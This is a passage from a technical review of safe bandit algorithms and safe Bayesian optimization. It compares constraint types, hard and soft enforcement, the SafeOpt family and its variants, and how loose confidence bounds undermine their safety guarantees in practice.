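A total budget is wrong for injuries. Elumar and colleagues suggest using one in clinical trials, with side effects counted against the budget. But a running total would let mild side effects in 100 patients offset severe ones in 60 others. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) describe knapsack methods as "banking" safety in some rounds and "spending" it in others, which they consider inappropriate when every round must be safe. They instead add up the violations from each round, so later caution cannot cancel them.

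### The constraints compared

| Constraint | What the learner promises | What it needs at the start | Can one round be severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget (Badanidiyuru and colleagues) | Actual total use stays within B | The ability to stop | Yes, even the first |
| Running total in expectation (Liu and colleagues) | Expected total stays within the limit after an initial period | The size of γ, but no known safe action | Yes, even the first |
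| Running total with certainty (Elumar and colleagues) | Actual total stays within ct in every round | The ability to skip a round at no cost | Yes, after saving enough |
| Conservative (Wu and colleagues) | Total reward stays above 1−α of the default's in every round | A default arm | Yes, after saving enough |
| Per-round (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Expected cost of every action stays within τ, with probability 1−δ | A known safe action with some slack | Not in expected cost, but noise can push the actual cost over τ |

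The conservative constraint is a running-total constraint with W_t equal to (1−α)μ₀ minus the expected reward. It is distinctive because the same quantity measures both reward and safety. The best arm therefore adds slack in every round, and once the learner has found it, the constraint no longer limits reward. If cost is separate from reward, the constraint can limit reward forever. In the example, the best mixture always uses the whole allowance, and the learner would earn more with a larger one.

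Gangrade and Saligrama's S-COLTS, a recent algorithm for per-round limits, needs less computation per round than earlier methods. Given a known safe action, it keeps every action within the limit with high probability. Its regret bound is similar in form to LC-LUCB's, with an extra factor of √d.

Regret compares a learner with the best policy under its own constraint, so it doesn't show how much the constraint reduces reward. In the example with arms A and B, a per-round limit of 0.5 permits only A, so a learner with no regret earns 400. Under the total budget, a learner with a regret of 100 earns 550. The per-round limit reduces reward this much because the learner has only two arms. If rewards and costs are linear and the learner can play an action halfway between A and B, that action earns 0.65 at a cost of 0.5, which the per-round limit permits. The best total is then 650 under either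 constraint.

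## What is gained if small violations are allowed?

The per-round algorithms described so far start from a known safe action and take another only after certifying that it is safe. They provide what researchers call hard enforcement, meaning that with high probability no action ever exceeds the limit. Soft enforcement allows violations but requires their total to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation per round shrinks toward zero.

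The total has to exclude any credit for cautious rounds, or the learner could save up slack as it can under a total budget. The usual measure therefore adds up only the positive part of each round's violation:

V_T = max(0, c(a_1) − τ) + … + max(0, c(a_T) − τ)

Alternating between the earlier arms A (cost 0.2) and B (cost 0.8) for 1,000 rounds uses exactly a total budget of 500. With a per-round limit of 0.5, however, arm B exceeds the limit by 0.3 in each of its 500 rounds, so V_T is 150 and grows in proportion to T. Because an unsafe action may earn more than the best safe one, soft enforcement also counts only the positive part of each round's regret. Regret is then the sum of max(0, μ* − μ(a_t)), so extra reward from an unsafe round cannot offset a low reward in a safe one.

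### Starting without a safe action

Under soft enforcement, the learner does not need to know a safe action in advance, because an unsafe first action only adds its excess over the safety limit to V_T. This excess is at most 1 if costs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner gets useful data from the action.

A suitable safe action can be hard to find. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, give the example of a drug that patients can take only with a proportional dose of a second drug, which controls its side effects. Giving neither drug is safe, but it satisfies the safety constraint with no slack, so it is useless as a starting point for hard enforcement.

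*Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) treats finding a safe action as a separate problem. The learner tests actions until it either finds one with nearly the largest possible safety gap or detects that no action is safe. Because it starts without a known safe action, it may try unsafe ones during the search.

### Keeping every arm that might be safe

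Soft enforcement also lets a learner try unrelated arms, which a hard per-round limit rules out. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, propose a "doubly optimistic" rule. After trying each arm once, the learner does the following in every round:

1. It computes a lower confidence bound on each arm's cost and keeps every arm whose bound is at most τ.
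2. It computes an upper confidence bound on the reward of each remaining arm and plays the arm with the highest.
3. It observes a reward and a cost, and updates that arm's bounds.

A pessimistic algorithm would use the upper bound on cost in step 1.

One of their test problems has three arms and a limit of 0.5. Each arm's mean reward equals its mean cost: 0.5 for arm 1, 0.3 for arm 2 and 0.7 for arm 3. Arm 1 is therefore the best safe arm. Suppose that observed averages equal true means and that the confidence radius after n plays is √(log T/(2n)), or about √(5/n) for a run of 20,000 rounds. An early round might look like this:

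| Arm | Mean reward and cost | Plays so far | Lowest plausible cost | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 15 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

At first, all three arms might be safe, so the learner plays arm 3. After about 125 plays, arm 3's lowest plausible cost exceeds 0.5 and the learner drops it. Arm 2 also gets at most about 125 plays, because by then its highest plausible reward is below 0.5. Over 20,000 rounds, the total violation and the total regret are each about 25. Under hard enforcement, a learner that knew only arm 2 to be safe could never try the others, and its regret would be 4,000.

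More generally, if an arm's cost exceeds the limit by e, the learner plays it at most on the order of log T/e² times before the lower confidence bound on its cost exceeds the limit. As under ordinary UCB, the learner plays a safe arm whose reward is Δ below the best at most about log T/Δ² times. If an arm is both unsafe and worse than the best safe arm, the larger gap determines the maximum number of plays. The best safe arm stays available as long as the confidence bounds hold.

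The counts grow with log T because the bounds widen slightly as the run goes on, so the learner occasionally retries an arm it had dropped. Chen and colleagues use sharper bounds, and the main term in their theorem is about 120 plays of arm 3 in 20,000 rounds and 148 in 200,000. They show that, in long runs, no algorithm that does well on every problem can improve on the theorem's bound by more than a factor of two.

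Slightly unsafe arms take much longer to rule out than clearly unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues ran simulations based on a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, in which 20.9% of patients on 150 mg had infections. They set the limit at 21%, but with a limit of 20%, they would expect to need about 100,000 rounds just to bring the share of patients on that dose below a third. Each patient on that dose would add only 0.009 to V_T, so total violation can stay fairly small even when the number of unsafe rounds is large.

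### Linear costs and the limits of precision

Gangrade and colleagues extend the rule to linear rewards and costs in an algorithm called DOSS. DOSS considers every action that is safe under at least one plausible set of cost weights, and plays the one with the highest plausible reward. Unlike ROFUL, it does not shorten the chosen action to make it safe.

In the earlier one-drug example, where the cost limit is 0.4 and the best dose is 0.5, a pessimistic learner always loses some reward and DOSS always exceeds the limit. Suppose the estimated cost is 0.8 per unit and may be wrong by 0.2. The pessimistic learner assumes a cost of 1.0 per unit and gives a dose of 0.40. DOSS assumes 0.6 per unit and gives 0.67, which exceeds the cost limit by 0.13. When the possible error falls to 0.05, the doses are 0.47 and 0.53, and DOSS exceeds the limit by 0.03.

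If the confidence bounds hold, DOSS always considers the true best action, so the action it chooses has an optimistic reward estimate at least as high as the best action's true reward. The chosen action's shortfall in reward and its violation of the constraint are each at most the remaining uncertainty about that action. Over T rounds this uncertainty adds up to order d√T, ignoring logarithms, which bounds both regret and total violation.

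Regret is much lower if the set of available actions is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A best safe action then lies at a corner, where d of the limits meet. DOSS can never locate this corner exactly, but it soon identifies which limits meet there. For a fixed problem, it uses a wrong set of limits only on the order of d²·log²T times. Under a mild technical condition, when it uses the right set, its action earns at least as much as the best safe action, as in the one-drug example. Total regret is therefore of order log²T, while violation remains of order √T.

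Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep both total regret and total violation below order √T on every problem. Suppose a learner wants the highest dose between 0 and 1 whose cost is at most 0.25, and the cost per unit is either 0.495 or 0.505. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner cannot reliably tell which after 10,000 rounds. If the cost per unit is 0.495, every dose below 0.5 loses at least 0.005 of reward, and if it is 0.505, every dose of 0.5 or more exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025. At least 5,000 of the doses fall on the same side of 0.5, so in one of the two cases the learner has a regret of roughly 25 or a violation of roughly 12. With 100 times as many rounds and a tenth of the difference in cost, these totals are ten times larger, which is the √T rate.

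Hard enforcement has no violation and regret of order √T, while DOSS has very low regret and violation of order √T. It is hard to keep both totals low because doing so requires locating the edge of the safe set exactly. With a finite list of actions, both can be of order log²T. The same is true if violations smaller than some tolerance ε do not count, and DOSS does not need to know ε in advance.

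Gangrade and colleagues compared DOSS with Safe-LTS, the pessimistic Thompson sampling algorithm, on a problem with two features. After 10,000 rounds, DOSS had an average regret of about zero and a total violation of about 800. Safe-LTS had no violation but a regret of over 7,000, more than a third of the 20,000 in reward that the best safe action would have earned. But DOSS's average violation of 0.08 a round was not negligible, since it was 16% of the limit of 0.5.

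DOSS is also slow. The practical version solves (2d)^(m+1) optimisation problems in every round, where d is the number of features and m is the number of unknown constraints. With nine features and nine constraints, that is about 3.6 trillion problems per round.

### Replacing the search with random noise

Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling (COLTS) avoids this search. In each round, it adds random noise to the estimated reward and cost weights, with more noise in directions it has tested less. It then finds the best action as if the noisy weights were true, which only requires solving an ordinary linear program if the known limits on actions are linear.

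The noise has to give the true best action a reasonable chance of looking safe and at least as rewarding as it is. If the reward and each constraint have independent noise, every draw must be favourable in the same round. With nine constraints and a one-in-four chance for each draw, all ten draws would be favourable about once in a million rounds.

Gangrade and Saligrama instead draw one random vector, add it to the estimated reward weights and subtract it from the estimated weights of every constraint. Suppose the best action's estimated reward is up to 0.1 too low and its estimated costs are up to 0.1 too high. A draw that raises the estimated reward by at least 0.1 lowers each estimated cost by the same amount, so a single draw can make up for all these errors, however many constraints there are.

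The three versions of COLTS use this noise differently. S-COLTS, the hard version, first plays its known safe action repeatedly to estimate that action's slack. Later, it moves each proposed action toward the safe one until the result is certified safe.

E-COLTS needs some action with slack to exist, but the learner does not have to know which one. The algorithm plays each proposed action unchanged and regularly tries a fixed set of varied actions. This forced exploration eventually ensures that the noisy problem has a solution.

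R-COLTS requires only that some action satisfies the constraints, even with no slack. In each round, it draws the noise many times, solves the problem for each draw and plays the solution with the highest predicted reward. In round 1,000, with an error probability of 0.05, the theory requires about 70 draws. Repeated draws also avoid a failure that Chen and colleagues found in ordinary Thompson sampling with separate arms. If the best arm's cost is exactly at the limit, the cost sampled in a single draw often exceeds it, so the learner keeps rejecting that arm and the learner's regret grows in proportion to T.

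In the table, Δ is the difference in reward between an action and the best safe action, and g is the action's safety gap. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, except where the whole bound is logarithmic.

| Method | What it needs | Regret | Violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | A known safe action with slack | (1 + Δ/g)·d^(3/2)·√T | None, with high probability | One linear program |
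| E-COLTS | Some action with slack, not necessarily known | As S-COLTS for the most favourable action, plus a term in 1/g⁴ | d^(3/2)·√T | One linear program |
| R-COLTS | Some safe action | d^(3/2)·√T | d^(3/2)·√T | On the order of log t linear programs |
| DOSS | Some safe action | d√T, or log²T on a polytope | d√T | (2d)^(m+1) programs, with bounds worse by √d |

E-COLTS can benefit from an action with a large safety gap even when that action is unknown. But the extra term can be large, since 1/g⁴ is 10,000 when the gap g is 0.1.

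Gangrade and Saligrama tested the algorithms on a problem with nine features and nine constraints, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. The soft version, with one draw per round and no forced exploration, had a median regret of about 600. The total violation was about 3,300, or 0.066 per round. Since each limit was 0.27, the worst constraint exceeded its limit by about a quarter on average. One extra draw per round reduced regret substantially and increased violation slightly.

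S-COLTS and Safe-LTS broke no constraints in any run. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret and was 5.2 times as fast, taking about 19 minutes for all 100 runs, compared with 97 for Safe-LTS. All these tests used about a tenth of the noise that the regret proofs require, so the measured regret is for an algorithm that explores less than the one in the theorems. The safety proof for S-COLTS holds at any noise level.

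### Choosing between hard and soft enforcement

Soft enforcement is most attractive when the known safe actions have little slack. In the earlier example, LC-LUCB's regret bound had a safety factor of 61 when the safety gap was 0.01. The bounds for DOSS and R-COLTS have no such factor.

*Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an early version of the DOSS paper, argues that many limits are less strict than they look. Engineers build in safety margins, and a slightly higher dose usually has a slightly larger effect. A limit on expected cost also permits some harm. If doctors accept a 10% risk of an adverse event, a dose with a 10.5% risk adds about five events per 1,000 patients.

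This argument depends on how harm grows with the size of a violation. Gangrade and colleagues analyse penalties equal to the excess raised to a power h. Their bound on DOSS's total penalty is of order log²T if h is 2, √T if h is 1 and T^(3/4) if h is 1/2. As h approaches zero, all violations are penalised almost equally and the bound approaches order T, because DOSS may exceed the limit slightly in nearly every round. Soft enforcement therefore offers little protection when even a slight violation causes most of the harm, as when a load breaks a cable.

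Hard enforcement is necessary when a single violation is intolerable. Liaw and Plaut note that requiring zero or near-zero violation accounts for irreparable errors. Allowing total violation of order √T does not protect against such errors, because the total can include a few very large violations, which are most likely early on, when the learner knows least. Chen and colleagues ask whether a learner could begin with doubly optimistic choices and become pessimistic once it has enough data. In a clinical trial, this would put the first patients at greater risk to protect later ones.

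## How does safe Bayesian optimization enlarge the set of options known to be safe?

The hard algorithms for linear costs can estimate the cost of an untried action because the costs of all actions depend on the same few weights. Many systems are not that simple. For example, as an engineer raises a setting on a robot's controller, the robot may respond faster at first and then start to shake. Safe Bayesian optimization instead assumes that similar options have similar outcomes. The learner tests a few options known to be safe, uses the results to certify some of their neighbours as safe, and repeats the process with the newly certified options.

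Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for finding a good setting of a system when each trial is slow or expensive. The learner fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Most safe versions aim to identify the best option by the end and do not count the reward lost during learning. They usually require a safety score to stay at or above a threshold h. A limit τ on the cost c(x) fits this form, with τ − c(x) as the score and zero as the threshold.

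### Predicting untested options

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values at any set of points as jointly normal random variables. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−s²/(2ρ²))

where s is the distance between the points and ρ is the length scale. The correlation is 0.61 for points one length scale apart and 0.01 for points three length scales apart.

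After t measurements, the model's prediction for a point x has the posterior mean and variance

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x)

Here y is the vector of measured values, K_t is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of tested points, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each tested point, and λ accounts for noise.

Suppose the learner has measured a value of 1 at a single point and λ is 0.01. At that point, the model predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half a length scale away, it predicts 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.48, and one length scale away, it predicts 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At three length scales, the prediction is almost 0 and the standard deviation is almost 1, as if there were no data.

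### Turning predictions into guarantees

These predictions are reliable only if the true function is about as smooth as the kernel implies. Most safety proofs therefore assume a bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), written ‖f‖. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, centred at points z_1, z_2, ... with weights a_1, a_2, .... For a finite sum, ‖f‖² is the sum of a_i·a_j·k(z_i, z_j) over all i and j. A single kernel bump of height 0.3 has norm 0.3. Subtracting one bump of height 1 from another centred half a length scale away gives a function that also peaks at about 0.3, but its norm is 0.48 because it changes more quickly.

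Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every point x and every round t satisfy

|f(x) − μ_{t−1}(x)| ≤ β_t·σ_{t−1}(x)

where β_t = ‖f‖ + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ)))

The first term, ‖f‖, covers the error that would remain even without noise, because the model pulls its predictions toward zero and smooths over detail. Before any trial, this part of the bound means that |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖. The learner does not know ‖f‖, so it has to use an upper limit.

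The second term accounts for noise, whose scale R is called σ in the definition of sub-Gaussian noise. The maximum information gain, γ_{t−1}, is the most that any t−1 measurements could reveal about the function under the model. γ_t is the largest possible value of ½·log det(I + K_t/λ) for t measurements. It grows slowly because measurements at nearby inputs provide largely the same information. With d inputs, it is of order d·log t for a linear kernel and (log t)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel.

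With a norm of 1, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β_t is 1.28 at the start, 1.53 when γ reaches 10 and 1.69 when γ reaches 20. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises β_t at γ = 10 only to 1.61. The theorem sets λ slightly above 1, so 99 measurements of one point reduce its posterior standard deviation to about 0.1. If β_t is 1.53, the learner then knows the function's value at that point to within about 0.15.

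### One round of SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) credits with the most popular way of identifying the safe set. In the original version, f is both the reward and the safety score. The learner has a finite list of options, a Lipschitz constant L and a seed set S_0 of safe options. In each round t, it does the following:

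1. It computes a confidence interval for every option and intersects it with the previous one, so the lower bound l_t(x) never falls and the upper bound u_t(x) never rises.
2. It certifies an option x′ if some option x in the previous certified set satisfies l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance. These options form the new certified set S_t.
3. It finds the potential maximizers, the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in S_t.
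4. It finds the potential expanders, the certified options that would certify at least one new option if their true value equalled their upper bound.
5. It tests the potential maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

Suppose the options lie along a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. If the lower bound at x = 0 is 0.6, the learner can certify options up to 0.3, because the value can fall by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 over that distance. The intervals might then look like this:

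| Option | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Potential maximizer | Potential expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | no | yes |

Option 0.3 cannot be the best, because option 0 is worth at least 0.60. SafeOpt tests it anyway, because its value is the most uncertain and testing it may enlarge the safe set. If the test raises the option's lower bound to 0.4, the learner can certify options another 0.2 away, up to 0.5. A learner that always chose the certified option with the highest upper bound would have tested 0.1 instead.

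### What the theorem guarantees

SafeOpt cannot promise to find the best of all safe options, so Sui and colleagues define the options it can hope to reach. If the learner knows the values in a set S to within ε, it can extend the set to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}

The safely reachable set is the result of starting from S_0 and repeating this step until it adds no new options. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every option SafeOpt tests is safe, and after a finite number of trials t*, the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best one in the safely reachable set.

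The proof of safety is by induction. Assume that the confidence intervals all hold. The seeds are safe by assumption. Now suppose that SafeOpt certifies x′ in round t on the strength of an option x in the previous certified set. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the second uses the confidence bound, and the third is the certification rule. So if every option in S_{t−1} is safe, every option in S_t is also safe. Every certified option stays certified because lower bounds never decrease.

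The safety argument does not depend on how the learner chooses among certified options. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses SafeOpt's sets with a different kind of uncertainty bound, and its argument likewise requires only that every test lie inside the certified set. Researchers can therefore change step 5 without affecting safety, and most variants change it.

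Convergence does depend on step 5. While the certified set stays the same, repeated tests shrink the widest interval among the maximizers and expanders. Once all the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε, either the next test enlarges the set or the set already contains everything reachable. Each enlargement adds at least one option, so there can be only finitely many. The number of trials t* is the smallest t for which

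t/(β_t²·γ_t) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²

where N is the number of options reachable with perfect measurements and C is 8/log(1 + 1/σ²) for noise variance σ².

This bound is very loose. With 300 reachable options, a noise variance of 0.0025 and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 400,000 trials even if β_t²·γ_t is only 10. The original safety guarantee was also impractical because its multiplier was √(2B + 300γ_t·log³(t/δ)), where B is an upper bound on ‖f‖². With B = 1, γ_t = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is about 1,150. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, even 100 measurements of one option would then leave an interval of about ±11 for a value between −1 and 1, so the learner could not certify any option beyond its seeds. Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier largely removes this problem, provided the learner has a good upper bound on the norm.

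### Why a good region can stay out of reach

SafeOpt never certifies a region on the far side of an unsafe one, because a certificate covers every option within its radius. In the example, suppose the options are safe up to 0.6, unsafe at 0.7 and 0.8, and safe again from 0.9 onward, with the best option at 1.2. To certify 0.9 from 0.6, the learner would need a lower bound of at least 0.6 on the value at option 0.6. That would imply values of at least 0.4 and 0.2 at options 0.7 and 0.8, making them safe too. Since they are unsafe, the value at option 0.6 must be lower, and more tests cannot change that.

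A small safety margin can also stop the search. With options 0.1 apart, the learner has to establish a value of at least 0.2 at one option before it can certify the next. If the value stays at 0.15 over a stretch of options, the learner cannot cross it, even though every option there is safe. A finer grid would let the learner cross, unless the margin is smaller than the measurement accuracy ε.

Crossing an unsafe gap takes outside information, such as a second seed on the far side. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, get this information from similar systems. They tune simulated mobile-phone antennas while keeping enough users connected. To tune an antenna's tilt, their method finds the antenna with the most similar results for another setting, beamwidth, and adds data from that antenna to the model (ten points by default). In one illustration,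 the borrowed data produced three separate safe regions at the start. Whether such regions are actually safe depends on how well one antenna's data apply to another.

### SafeOpt's first tests

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB picks the option with the highest upper bound, regardless of safety, and Safe-UCB applies the same rule only within the certified set.

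The first experiment used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a grid of 50 by 50 options, with 100 random safe seeds for each function. After 100 trials, SafeOpt had found better options than Safe-UCB on average. Like an optimistic learner under a linear cost limit, Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it did not try low-reward options at the edge of the certified set. GP-UCB found better options than either because it could also search the unsafe region, but it tried many unsafe options, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to try any. Because the functions matched the model exactly, the experiment supports the theory but does not show what happens when the model is wrong.

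The second test used 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films on a scale from 1 to 5. The algorithm had to recommend films that the user would rate above the average of all ratings. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations. Some are possible even with a perfect model, because the theorem covers expected ratings, not the actual ratings used in the test.

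The third test used measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, from 351 electrical stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. Weak responses counted as unsafe. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while the other two algorithms safely explored a large part of the reachable set. In both tests on real data, the algorithms chose from recorded outcomes, so their choices put no person or animal at risk.

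### Separate safety constraints

Reward and safety often differ. For example, a robot's controller may follow its target closely while requiring more than the motors can deliver. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extend SafeOpt to several safety functions separate from the reward in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Their algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, measures all the functions in every trial and certifies an option only if it passes the test for each constraint. It models the functions together by adding an input that identifies the function, so a measurement of one can improve predictions of another. They used it to tune a quadrotor's controller.

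SafeOpt-MC can also account for conditions it does not control, such as a robot's battery level. Data collected under one condition then help certify settings for another. The guarantee holds only if the learner has at least one certified setting for every condition that arises.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also address a practical weakness of SafeOpt, which is that it needs a Lipschitz constant. If the constant is too high, the learner expands the safe set slowly or not at all, and if it is too low, the learner may test unsafe options. They therefore do without the constant and certify an option when all of its lower bounds from the Gaussian process are at or above the threshold. Safety still holds with probability at least 1−δ, but it is difficult to prove that the learner explores every reachable option.

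A Lipschitz constant sometimes certifies more points than the Gaussian process alone. Suppose the norm is at most 1, the length scale is 0.5, β_t is 1.5, and the learner has taken 99 measurements at x = 0, with an average of 0.7. The lower bound there is 0.54, so a Lipschitz constant of 2 certifies points up to 0.27, while the Gaussian process alone certifies points only up to 0.21. But the Gaussian process can combine measurements from several points, and if they show the score rising, it can certify points further ahead than the Lipschitz rule can.

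The two assumptions are closely related. For a squared exponential kernel, the Lipschitz constant is at most the norm divided by the length scale, so a norm of 1 and a length scale of 0.5 give the constant of 2 used in this example. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces L·d(x, x′) with the norm times a distance computed from the kernel, here √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). This product is never larger than L·d(x, x′), and a lower bound of 0.6 now certifies points up to 0.315 away instead of 0.3. The learner no longer needs a separate Lipschitz constant, but it still needs the right kernel and a valid upper bound on the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites safety violations caused by wrong model settings.

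### Expanding before optimizing

SafeOpt-MC tests the option with the widest interval for any function, which works poorly if the functions have different units, because an interval of 5 degrees is not comparable with one of 0.5 newtons. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids comparing reward with safety by splitting the search into two stages.

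The StageOpt algorithm first tests only potential expanders, always choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain. It stops when every expander's confidence interval is narrower than ε or when the time for this stage runs out. It then looks for the highest reward in the certified set, using any standard method, such as picking the option with the highest upper bound. Picking options this way is much less likely to trap the learner once the safe set has grown. Doctors could use the first stage to ask a patient only about comfort, and measure the benefit of treatment later.

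In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of options, the safety functions varied a tenth as much as the reward. Over 100 trials, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best options sooner. A third method limits the probability of violation in each trial separately. To keep the total risk at 10% over all 100, it had to limit the risk in each trial to 0.1%, and it then failed to find the best option.

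Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to find patterns of spinal cord stimulation that improved the grip of a person with tetraplegia, in 564 trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose no unsafe patterns, and the physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. From about trial 400, its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single patient. The method also assumes that the patient's response does not change over time, so if the patient recovered somewhat during the ten weeks, some of the improvement may not be due to the algorithm.

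### Choosing the most informative test

SafeOpt and StageOpt test the option with the most uncertain value, but that test may not reveal the most about which other options are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) directly measures how much a test reveals about safety. For any option z, it computes the entropy of whether z is safe. This entropy is highest, at 0.69 nats, when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it drops to about 0.11 when z has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

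The ISE algorithm calculates, for every pair of a certified point x and any point z, how much a test at x would reduce the entropy about whether z is safe, on average. It then tests the x from the pair with the largest reduction. Points that are almost certainly safe or almost certainly unsafe have little entropy left to reduce, so the learner wastes few trials on them.

This matters most when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose two certified points each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with a point z that has a 50% chance of being safe. If the noise variance is 0.01 at the first point and 1 at the second, testing the first reduces the entropy at z by about 0.37, and testing the second reduces it by about 0.15. ISE selects the first, while a rule based on the model's uncertainty ranks them equally.

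ISE also works when settings vary continuously, whereas SafeOpt needs a finite list of options. With 50 values for each of four settings, that list would have 6.25 million entries. Like the practical version of SafeOpt-MC, ISE uses the Gaussian process to certify points, without a Lipschitz constant. The 2022 theorem shows that if the certified set stops growing, the learner's uncertainty everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. It does not rule out that the set stops growing while more points are still reachable.

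Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) close this gap in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They define the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant, roughly as the points that the learner could certify step by step under every well-behaved Gaussian process, and prove that ISE eventually certifies all of it. They add a second criterion, which favours tests that give information about the highest reward. The combined algorithm, ISE-BO, learns the value of the best reachable option to any desired accuracy.

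### Limiting regret

None of these guarantees limits how much reward the learner loses during the search. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proves the first sublinear regret bounds for this setting, assuming that the reward and safety functions are random draws from known Gaussian processes. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, extends the two-phase Safe-LUCB from linear functions to Gaussian processes. The first phase tests randomly chosen seed options for T′ rounds and adds regret proportional to T′. The second phase adds regret of order β_T√(Tγ_T).

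The proof needs a much richer seed set than SafeOpt's, which can be a single option. The seeds must be varied enough for the learner to estimate the safety function everywhere by testing only them. If safety is linear in d inputs, d suitable options are enough. A quadratic function of two inputs requires six. For a squared exponential kernel, the required number is of order (d + log(T/ε))^d. With two inputs, 500 rounds and ε = 0.01, that is about 160, ignoring constants. In exchange, the learner competes with the best of all options that are safe by a margin of at least ε, even if an unsafe region separates that option from the seeds.

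Amani and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with 100 options and 500 rounds. It had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when the seed set was large, but did poorly when the seed set was small. With a seed set of intermediate size, StageOpt did well by comparison. A version that skipped the first phase had regret that grew almost linearly in every case, because it never expanded the safe set properly.

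In these tests, the first phase ended when the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. With the same noise and accuracy settings, the theorem would require a first phase of more than 70,000 rounds. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of all these algorithms have loose constants, which makes the algorithms hard to compare in theory.

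## Do the guarantees of safe Bayesian optimization hold in practice?

The proven multiplier β_t in SafeOpt's confidence bounds is loose, and it can be so large that the learner never certifies any point as safe beyond the ones it started with. Programmers have therefore used smaller values, which the safety proof does not cover. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven multiplier with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 in every round, and others chose 3 or 4.

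SafeOpt's safety proof requires the bounds to hold for every option in every round, and for one fixed function not drawn at random from the model. The proof doesn't apply with a multiplier of 2, since two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases only for a single normally distributed value.

### Testing the rule of thumb

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds alone. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at random points between 0 and 1, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. They checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, the function left these bounds in 27% of the data sets, and the rate varied widely between functions. Some of these failures may occur far from the data,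 where the bounds are ±2 and a function with norm 10 can easily exceed them.

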